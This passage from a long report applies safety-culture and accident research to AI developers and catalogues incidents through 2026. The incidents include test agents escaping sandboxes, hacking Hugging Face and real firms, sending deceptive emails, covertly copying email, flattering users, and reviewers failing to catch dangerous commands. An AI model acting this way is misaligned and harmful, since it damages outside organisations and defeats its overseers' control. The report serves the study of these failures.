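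Rasmussen's model has no equations and gives no rate of drift, so it can't predict when an organisation will reach the boundary. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned it into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift. This shows that his assumptions are enough to produce drift, but not that real organisations meet them.

His evidence comes largely from accident investigations, which can make rule-breaking seem more unusual than it was. He says himself that people practically never follow rules exactly, even in nuclear power plants, and that their departures are often sensible given their workload. Investigators can therefore find broken rules after almost any accident. To show drift, they would have to show that the departures had become larger or more frequent, as the record of O-ring damage does for *Challenger*.

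Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people adapt to them, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Safety campaigns counter the pressure to cut costs, but only while they continue. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. This requires measuring how close they are, because, he wrote, "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

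### Three safeguards, two of them gone

Organisations that handle serious dangers usually rely on several safeguards, so that one can fail without causing an accident. Rasmussen points out that this redundancy also hides drift, because breaking one safeguard has no visible effect while the others hold.

Suppose a model under test can harm outside computers only if a network filter, an automatic monitor and a human reviewer all fail to stop it. Each fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Then an engineer turns off the filter for a special test and forgets to turn it back on, and the reviewer starts approving everything without reading it. Without any visible change, the chance of failure has risen to 1%, ten thousand times higher than before.

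The table shows what the team would experience if the model tried something harmful five times a year.

| Safeguards still working | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average time between accidents | Chance of ten years without an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 200,000 years | more than 99.99% |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 years | 99.5% |
| One | 1 in 100 | 20 years | 61% |

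A team with only one of its three safeguards working would probably go ten years without an accident, so it could easily believe that all three still worked. Testing each safeguard separately would quickly reveal the failures. If the team sent a harmless request that the filter should block, it would learn the same day that the filter was off.

How often a team runs such tests makes a large difference. Suppose each safeguard has a 10% chance per year of lapsing unnoticed, and stays that way until someone tests and repairs it. If the team never tests them, after ten years all three will fail together in about 28% of attempts. If it tests each one yearly, at unrelated times, the average chance of all three failing together falls to about one in 4,500. With monthly tests it is about three in a million, close to the original design's failure rate.

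These figures are based on the optimistic assumption that safeguards lapse independently. The same deadline might lead one engineer to turn off the filter and another to skim the logs, just as the same cold affected both O-rings. A developer that counts its safeguards without asking what could weaken them all at once will overestimate its protection.

### Escapes from pathogen laboratories

Accidental releases are best documented at laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, because an escaped pathogen makes people or animals ill and investigators can often identify the strain. Several of the best-known cases resulted from poor maintenance.

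In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England, where a research institute and a vaccine company worked with the virus. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from the site's old drains and that vehicles had carried contaminated soil away. People had worried about the pipes for years, but the institute, the company and the government had not paid to replace them, and each year of delay saved money and seemed to do no harm.

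The 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk may have come from a much briefer lapse. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged air filter and left a note about it, but nobody copied the note into the logbook and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. His account is second-hand. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not acknowledge the military's role until 1992, so the public record of such accidents may have other gaps.

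In July 2014, a scientist clearing out a cold-storage room at the US National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. At least two contained live virus. Officially, only one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still held any. Nobody fell ill, but poor record-keeping had left the vials outside the security that protected the official stocks.

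SARS, a respiratory disease, escaped from laboratories through failures of daily procedure rather than upkeep. In Singapore in 2003, a student caught it from a sample of another virus that had become contaminated with SARS. In Taiwan later that year, a researcher caught it after cleaning up spilled waste. In Beijing in 2004, researchers handled virus they wrongly believed they had inactivated. The infection spread to people outside the laboratory, and one of them died.

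These three escapes happened within a year of an epidemic that had killed nearly 800 people, so the staff had hardly had time to forget the danger. Safeguards can fail because they were never good enough, as well as because people let them weaken. Inadequate safeguards may also explain OpenAI's incident in September 2026, which happened soon after the company had upgraded its security.

In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. The official inquiry thought the virus had probably travelled through an air duct, but experts disputed this at the university's trial, and nobody has established the route. The inquiry found that the laboratory fell well short of the standards of the time, and that inspectors had allowed the work to continue. The laboratory was due to close, and its head had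 increased the amount of work to finish his research. The case is hard to classify, but it looks like normalisation of deviance by both the laboratory and the inspectors.

### What the laboratory record can tell AI developers

Published accident rates for such laboratories are very uncertain. In 2014 Lipsitch and Inglesby, who estimated a much higher pandemic risk than Fouchier did, reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years at US high-containment laboratories. That is 0.2% per laboratory per year, the same rate Klotz started from, but with only four infections the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5%.

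They also reported three infections in 634,500 hours of work at a US government institute's laboratories, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. At that rate, a laboratory with four full-time workers would have an infection in about 4% of years, twenty times the other figure. The two datasets cover different periods and places, and laboratories may not have reported every infection. Most infected workers don't pass the disease to anyone, so neither figure is the chance of an outbreak.

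Applying these rates to AI would be a mistake. Developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, while a stored smallpox sample is no more dangerous this year than last. An AI model may also try many routes to complete its task, including ways out of containment, which a virus doesn't look for. Doctors can identify infected people by their symptoms and isolate or vaccinate those around them, as they did in Birmingham, but a stolen copy of a model's weights produces no such signs and nobody can quarantine it.

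AI is easier to contain than a virus in some ways. Running a large model takes expensive computers, while a virus needs only a host. Developers can also record everything a model does during a test and try out its containment thousands of times at little expense, which no laboratory could do with smallpox. The laboratory record is therefore better evidence of how people behave than of how often AI containment will fail. It shows that trained staff who know that a mistake could kill them still leave filters out, postpone repairs and lose track of what they have stored.

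### Reviewers who stop reading

Many AI developers rely on a person to approve the actions of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. Human approval is one of the few safeguards whose decline is easy to measure.

In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* (2026), Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer in Amazon's security division, says that people repeatedly asked to approve an AI agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to a new emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm at first but, after weeks of false ones, eventually misses a real emergency. Amazon instead strictly limits what each agent can do and holds whoever deployed it responsible for the result. Brandwine spoke from experience and gave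 no figures, and Amazon has a commercial interest in agents that don't have to wait for people.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

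That figure means little by itself, because users would be right to approve 97% of requests if only the other 3% were harmful. Anthropic thinks most of the requests are probably routine. A better test is to insert commands that people should reject. According to the software blog Hyrax, Anthropic did this, and testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline during a session.

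The decline fits Brandwine's description, but fatigue is only part of the problem, because even fresh reviewers missed more than four in five dangerous commands. Many of the commands may have been hard to judge, or the testers may have trusted the agent from the start. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people still exercise judgement when they have fewer, larger decisions to make.

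Anthropic published its results while promoting the feature that replaces manual approval, so an independent test would be more convincing. If the figures are right, a tired reviewer adds very little to the classifier. The classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands, and a reviewer who independently stopped 5% of those would reduce the share that gets through only to about 10.5%. A developer that counted the two as separate, nearly reliable layers would badly overestimate its protection.

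### Trusting agents because nothing has happened

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay. He was concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and an AI system reads and follows them. He argued that companies were coming to rely on AI output they had no good reason to trust, and were treating the lack of a successful attack as a sign of security.

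In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a blog post about the essay, Willison (2025) asked whether anyone would care about the problem before an attack caused enough economic harm to make headlines. The team in the example had the same difficulty with its skipped network checks. An O-ring's chance of failing depended on physical conditions such as temperature, but the risk from an attacker can rise much more suddenly. A weakness that nobody has bothered to exploit may be exploited a thousand times in the week after someone finds a profitable use for it. A clean record is therefore even weaker evidence of security than of safety from accidents.

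Rehberger offers a warning but no measurements. Companies that give agents more access may have correctly judged that the benefits outweigh the occasional loss. Before calling this normalisation of deviance, one would want evidence that a company set itself a standard, fell short of it and then came to accept the shortfall.

### Anthropic's narrower security standard

AI developers' written policies make it possible to check whether a standard has changed. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard sets out how the company should protect a model's weights from theft once the model could, for example, significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons.

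Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 31 March 2025, promised controls against "most insider risk". It excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2, in force from 14 May, promised controls only against "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the ASL-3 protections.

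The change is larger than it looks because the new version defines a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition is based on access rather than skill, so an ordinary engineer with the right permissions counts as sophisticated.

Anthropic called this a minor revision and explained it in the policy's list of changes. It thought biological misuse was more likely to come from many users getting around a model's safeguards than from theft of the weights, and that the "relatively small number" of employees able to steal them did not significantly affect the risk. For models able to automate AI research, it was more worried about the models sabotaging the company from inside.

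These reasons have some force, but the standard still covers organised criminals, and a criminal group could break into the account of an employee with access. Protecting the weights against such a group is hard without also limiting what that employee's account can do. Stolen weights could also spread to many users. Since Anthropic didn't say how many employees had the relevant access, outsiders can't tell whether the new exclusion covers a handful of people or much of the technical staff.

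The timing suggests that Anthropic relaxed the standard because it was about to apply, but it doesn't prove that the company would have failed to meet it. In an earlier case, Anthropic did miss its own standard. It reported in 2024 that it had finished a set of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed, lower-quality testing. The longer interval may well have been an improvement, but in both cases the company was changing its own standard and judging its own reasons for doing so, as it did again in 2026 when it changed its pledge to pause.

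Neither change is a clear case of normalisation of deviance, because Anthropic made them deliberately and published them. Anyone can compare the two footnotes, whereas few people outside NASA could have seen its O-ring standard change. Under the 2025 policy, executives also had to re-approve the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, and the company planned a roughly yearly outside review of whether it was following its procedures. Such reviews can catch safeguards that have lapsed unnoticed, but they don't protect against the company rewriting the standard itself.

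### Organisations that kept their standards

Some organisations have done dangerous work for decades with very few serious accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations, and they show that safeguards do not have to weaken over time.

The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. The last was the *Thresher*, which sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board, probably after a pipe failed and let in seawater. That December the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme to make sure submarines stay watertight and can recover from flooding. The Navy has since lost one submarine at sea, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

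SUBSAFE covers only the parts of a submarine that matter for those two purposes, which makes it easier to be very strict about them. The Navy requires documented evidence, such as test results and measurements, that each part meets the standard, and an engineer's assurance is not enough. Separate groups set the technical standards and check compliance, and the managers responsible for cost and schedule can't overrule them. Auditors regularly look for lapses, and people born long after the *Thresher* sank learn its story in yearly training.

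The Navy also expected discipline to weaken over time. In the mid-1980s it reviewed whether this had happened in the SUBSAFE programme, and in 1985 it gave the staff who check compliance an independent office. SUBSAFE probably doesn't deserve all the credit for the safety record, since submarines improved in other ways and many of those lost earlier were much more primitive.

Unlike navies, airlines compete for customers, yet flying has become far safer. MIT statistician Arnold Barnett estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Regulators impose minimum standards on every airline, so none can save money by dropping below them. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which US pilots can report their own mistakes, usually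 without a penalty, so the industry can learn from near misses as well as crashes.

Aviation's safety checks need upkeep too. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators found serious weaknesses in how the US regulator had approved the plane. The regulator had handed much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. For years this saved time and money without causing obvious harm, as skipping a precaution usually does.

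AI developers could copy much of what has worked in these organisations, such as separating the people who check from those who have to meet the deadline. They would find it harder to copy the conditions in which it worked. Submarines and airliners stay in service for decades, so people can learn and test a standard before it goes out of date, while a frontier developer may replace its best model within months. Both industries also learned from disasters that killed at most hundreds of people and left everyone else able to improve the rules.

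## How AI systems have been released or got out by accident

AI developers have a short record of accidents, much of it from 2026. Model weights have leaked, faulty updates have reached users, and systems being tested have broken into outside computers. None of these accidents was a catastrophe, but they are better evidence of which precautions fail at AI developers, and how long a failure can go unnoticed, than accidents involving submarines or smallpox laboratories.

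### Leaked weights

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers for non-commercial use only, deciding on applications case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not recall the ones people had already downloaded.

Meta had given complete copies of the model to many outsiders and was relying on all of them to keep the files private, so the leak didn't require breaking into its computers. Small chances of a lapse add up across many recipients, just as they do across many developers. In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta criticising how little it had done to prevent the leak.

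Hobbyists were soon running LLaMA on home computers, but no serious harm from the leak seems to have come to light. In July 2023, less than five months after the leak, Meta itself released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

Mistral, a French developer, lost control of a model in a similar way in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an old Mistral model and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had put a watermark in the copy, a hidden identifying mark that can help a company find out who leaked a file but can't prevent the leak.

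No leading developer seems to have confirmed a leak or theft of its best model's weights in 2025 or 2026. This is weaker evidence of good security than it sounds, because a theft can go unnoticed when the thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, and a developer that discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet.

AI companies have also had smaller lapses. In May 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had left an access key on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. The key gave access to dozens of private models, including unreleased versions of xAI's Grok. A security company had warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code and blamed human error in packaging the software. That spring, unauthorised users also gained access to Anthropic's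 restricted Mythos Preview model, reportedly through an outside vendor. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* connects such incidents to Anthropic's later trouble with a testing contractor.

None of these lapses is known to have exposed any weights. Someone with a stolen key can use a model but can't copy it, and the developer can cancel the key.

### Faulty models and updates

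OpenAI never released the model with the reversed reward sign that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. In 2019 its researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, on people's ratings of its text. According to OpenAI, a mistake reversed both the reward and a penalty that kept the text close to ordinary language. Reversing only the reward would probably have produced gibberish. With both reversed, the model wrote fluent text that earned the worst possible ratings. This text was sexually explicit, because OpenAI had told its raters to give such text very low ratings.

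The raters could see what was happening but had no way to stop the training, and the researchers were asleep. OpenAI later suggested that a system like Toyota's, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line, could have prevented the problem.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

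OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. Its standard tests found nothing wrong, partly because none measured flattery, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Like the Morton Thiokol engineers before the *Challenger* launch, the testers had a concern but no numbers to support it. OpenAI released exactly the model it had approved, so this was closer to a misjudged release than to a faulty shipment.

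Grok's failures on the social network X in 2025 are a better example of a faulty release. On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed the bot's instructions without permission and bypassed its review process. The company promised extra checks on such changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day.

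Less than eight weeks later, another update led Grok to praise Adolf Hitler and post antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and blamed outdated code, separate from the language model itself, which was live for 16 hours and made the bot echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Either xAI had not fully carried out its promises from May, or those promises were not enough to prevent this.

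### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Developers measure how well a model could attack computers by giving it practice targets inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from everything else. They usually switch off some of the public version's safeguards to find out what the model could do without them, so few other protections remain if the sandbox fails.

In July 2026, OpenAI's containment failed during an internal test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, though they should not have been able to communicate. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack,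 according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. The attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had received warnings. On 12 May an agent left a message for others on a shared internal service, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, repaired the service and resumed testing, but the people leading that response did not understand what the agents had been doing. By 8 July the agents had internet access again.

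Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The July repair resembles NASA's treatment of falling foam as a maintenance problem, because it fixed the visible damage but not the cause.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

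By then the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of one, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models. The agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails OpenAI already uses for its public products would have detected the incident. But an OpenAI employee told Booth (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026) that models under evaluation ran on a separate system, which the company did not monitor by default.

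Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. At OpenAI's request, they looked only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The account of what OpenAI knew in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

### Four developers and one contractor

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations across six of these runs, the earliest in April. All six were from tests by Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for several frontier developers.

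The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of information hidden on a practice computer. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet connection, but it did have one, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up and neither had checked.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the practice target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 outside systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

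Irregular told other customers about similar cases. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test, again because the site had the same name as the practice target. On 5 August a Meta spokesperson confirmed a case and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). According to Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Meta's model also changed the other company's internal systems. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned in a letter whether Meta's own containment and monitoring had been adequate, and blaming Irregular does not answer that question.

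Google took the longest to disclose its incident. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, that Irregular told Google in late July, and that Google made this public only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said it did not need to disclose the incident because the model did no damage and stopped each time it recognised a real company. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find weaknesses in its systems, but these three companies had not invited anyone to do so. Google did inform the three companies and federal authorities.

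Google also argued that the model had "acted appropriately", but three runs are little evidence for that. When Anthropic repeatedly re-ran its research model from points in the original transcript, the model continued the attack more than half the time, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

### Which cases involved Irregular

News reports have sometimes confused these cases with the attack on Hugging Face. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) places Irregular at the centre of that attack too. But OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement that the attack began during an internal evaluation, and on 4 August it described the Irregular case as separate. The companies' statements therefore connect Irregular with one case at OpenAI, one at Meta, Google's case and all of Anthropic's, but not with the attack on Hugging Face.

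Irregular describes the cases as more closely connected than its customers do. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario and says the public disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". It admits that "human oversight" led its engineers to choose a company name that belonged to a real domain. But Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios, and only one involved such a name.

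In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, computer scientist Alan Woodward said that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one. He also complained that outsiders could not check anything in Irregular's post. Irregular said it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google still had not done so, though Irregular had told it in late July.

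Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But before a release, a developer runs at least thousands of test simulations, often in two or three days. At a rate of one in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 would have a 39% chance of at least one incident.

### What a shared contractor does to the odds

The simple formula for adding up risks assumes that developers fail independently. If they did, four of them would rarely have the same kind of accident within a few months. Suppose that each of four developers has a 1% chance per year of a test accident through its own mistakes, and that all four use one contractor, which has a 5% chance per year of a mistake that affects them all. Each developer's total chance of an accident is then about 6% per year.

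| Chance in a given year | If the four failed independently | With the shared contractor |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer has an accident | 22% | 9% |
| All four have an accident | about 1 in 80,000 | about 1 in 20 |

Like any common cause, the shared contractor makes a year without accidents more likely, but it also makes an accident at all four developers about 4,000 times more likely. The numbers are invented, and a real contractor's mistake would not always affect every customer, but the example shows why the breaches at four developers are poor evidence that each is careless in its own way. The breaches are closer to evidence that one supplier made a mistake and its four customers failed to catch it.

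The customers also played a part. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem, and any of the four could have done either. They probably relied on Irregular because it specialised in testing, and each may have been somewhat reassured that the others used it too.

Sharing a contractor also helped once Anthropic had found the fault. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. If each developer had used a different contractor with a similar fault, Anthropic's search would not have exposed the other contractors' faults.

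### The incident that Anthropic's first search missed

In a later post, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which it had missed earlier and found in August while collecting records for METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system during a test built by the same partner. Its attempts to abandon the task failed, and it went on to read a user's personal information, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

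Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour, largely because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It now thinks that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. Anthropic edited the record of the PyPI incident to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, then ran the model again from that point. Mythos 5 kept taking harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

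In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened without the open connection, but its July account placed too much of the blame on the set-up. Even a developer that is trying to be transparent may give too favourable a first explanation of an accident, because it is working quickly from incomplete records.

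### Accidents without the contractor

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, had its own incident in July. It had given the models internet access to make a test more realistic. It had told them which systems to attack, but not how they could use the rest of the internet. The institute identified 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Record reports that Mythos 5 created fake online personas, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to its developers.

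The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. A spokesperson said its investigation had found no harm. The institute changed its testing rules and described the incident as a sign of "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

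OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of other incidents since July. Kahn reports that some of its agents' attacks affected government websites in the United States and Australia, including a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In other incidents, agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users, 53 in total. The Medicare attack was public by 23 September. OpenAI had by then reported no incident later than 20 July, so the attack was at least two months old.

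On 20 September an OpenAI agent that should have had no internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI had already fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and this was the first incident it reported after strengthening its containment and monitoring in August. The company paused training again because of it, though nobody has reported any harm.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI isn't sure why, but thinks the behaviour may have come from safety training meant to make models resist prompt injection.

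### How long it took anyone to notice

| Case | Lapse in care | Who noticed | Delay before detection and disclosure | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Sent full copies to many outsiders | The public | None, because the leak itself was public | None known to be serious |
| Mistral's model, January 2024 | Trusted a customer with a copy | The public | Mistral confirmed it within days | None known to be serious |
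| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Had no test for flattery and overruled testers' doubts | Users | Withdrawal began after three days | Flattery and bad advice |
| Grok, May 2025 | Let a change get around review | Users | Hours; xAI explained it the next day | Political claims in unrelated replies |
| Grok, July 2025 | Let outdated code go live | Users | Hours; xAI explained it within days | Antisemitic posts |
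| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Failed to act on earlier signs | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI noticed after eight days and disclosed it two days later | Stolen credentials and private data |
| Anthropic and Irregular, from April 2026 | Left an internet connection open | Anthropic | Up to three months to notice, then six days to disclose | Breaches at three organisations |
| Anthropic and Irregular, January 2026 | Left an internet connection open | Anthropic | About seven months to notice, then weeks to disclose | Access to a user's personal information |
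| OpenAI and Irregular, 2026 | Left an internet connection open | Irregular | OpenAI disclosed it six days after Irregular's warning | Breach of a real website |
| Meta and Irregular, 2026 | Left an internet connection open | Irregular | Meta confirmed it about a week after Irregular's warnings | Changes to a company's systems |
| Google and Irregular, May 2026 | Left an internet connection open | Irregular | About two months to notice, then seven weeks to disclose | Breaches at three companies, with no damage according to Google |
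| UK institute, July 2026 | Gave unclear rules for using the internet | The institute | Three days to notice, then a week to disclose | None found |
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | Left a gap in network restrictions | OpenAI | OpenAI disclosed it after five days | None reported |

People noticed the faulty updates within hours or days because many users saw the results. Only the developer and its contractor could see what a model did during a private test, and for months nobody at either company looked closely enough. The affected organisations did not reliably notice either. Anthropic reached two of its three affected organisations before its July post, and neither had detected the intrusion.

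Monitoring that runs late can't stop an accident, though it may help people learn from it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI's alert came almost a week after it ended. The UK institute responded much more quickly, which shows that faster detection is possible, at least when people are actively watching a test.

Most developers announced an incident within a week of learning about it. Google was an exception, and so was OpenAI in the case of a different unreleased model, which ignored its instructions and posted test results on GitHub. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened.

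### Limited harm and missing cases

There are no reports of anyone being injured in these accidents. In the 2026 incidents, other organisations lost data and credentials and had to spend time repairing their systems. The harm was limited partly because outsiders had their own defences. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its servers, and PyPI's automatic checks removed Claude's malicious software after about an hour. The models were also pursuing narrow goals, usually finding the answer to a test. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to copy itself elsewhere or hide what it had done.

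The harm stayed small mainly because of what the models happened to be looking for and whose computers they reached, both of which could be different next time. The developers' precautions had little to do with it. Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

The list includes organisations with a reputation for taking safety seriously, such as Anthropic and the UK institute. Being on the list doesn't show that they are less careful than others. A developer that never tests whether its models can attack computers can't have an accident during such a test, though it may release a dangerous model without knowing. Anthropic also found its cases because it searched for them. A developer that has reported no incidents may have had none or may not have looked for them.

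The known cases are a minimum. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company before July. Laws in California and New York require developers to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even the attack on Hugging Face probably did not meet that threshold. Irregular has not said how many incidents occurred in its tests. In Google's case, the public learned of the breaches because a newspaper asked about them.

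Outsiders have also found signs of incidents that no developer has confirmed. Transluce, an independent research organisation, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. It also described attempts on a Canadian government website that resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, but KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Transluce did not confidently attribute them to the company.

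Most of the confirmed cases come from a few American developers. One exception involved ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME noted that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counts a broader set of incidents, in which AI systems reportedly acted outside their operators' control. Hindustan Times reports that it recorded 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. Most are presumably far less serious than the break-ins. The rise could mean accidents were becoming more common, but it is small, and the attack on Hugging Face had just given many more people a reason to look for them.

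## What developers' conduct shows about their care

A developer's conduct offers evidence of how careful it is beyond its accident record, which is a poor guide. Developers have made promises about safety, published reports on their models and, in 2026, delayed some of their work to lower the risk. A company gives up very little when it makes a promise, so a promise is weaker evidence of care than a delay that lets a rival catch up.

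### What OpenAI's framework requires

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are a developer's own rules for what dangers to test for and what safeguards to then apply. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how firmly the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which contains the clause about rivals, binds the company.

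Coggins and colleagues sorted the passages of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework by how strongly they push somebody to act, from requiring an action to requesting, encouraging or merely allowing it. The scale comes from research on how objects shape what people do. A locked door prevents entry, for example, while visitors can ignore a sign asking them to knock. They also compared the dangers OpenAI had chosen to test for with 24 categories of AI risk from an MIT database.

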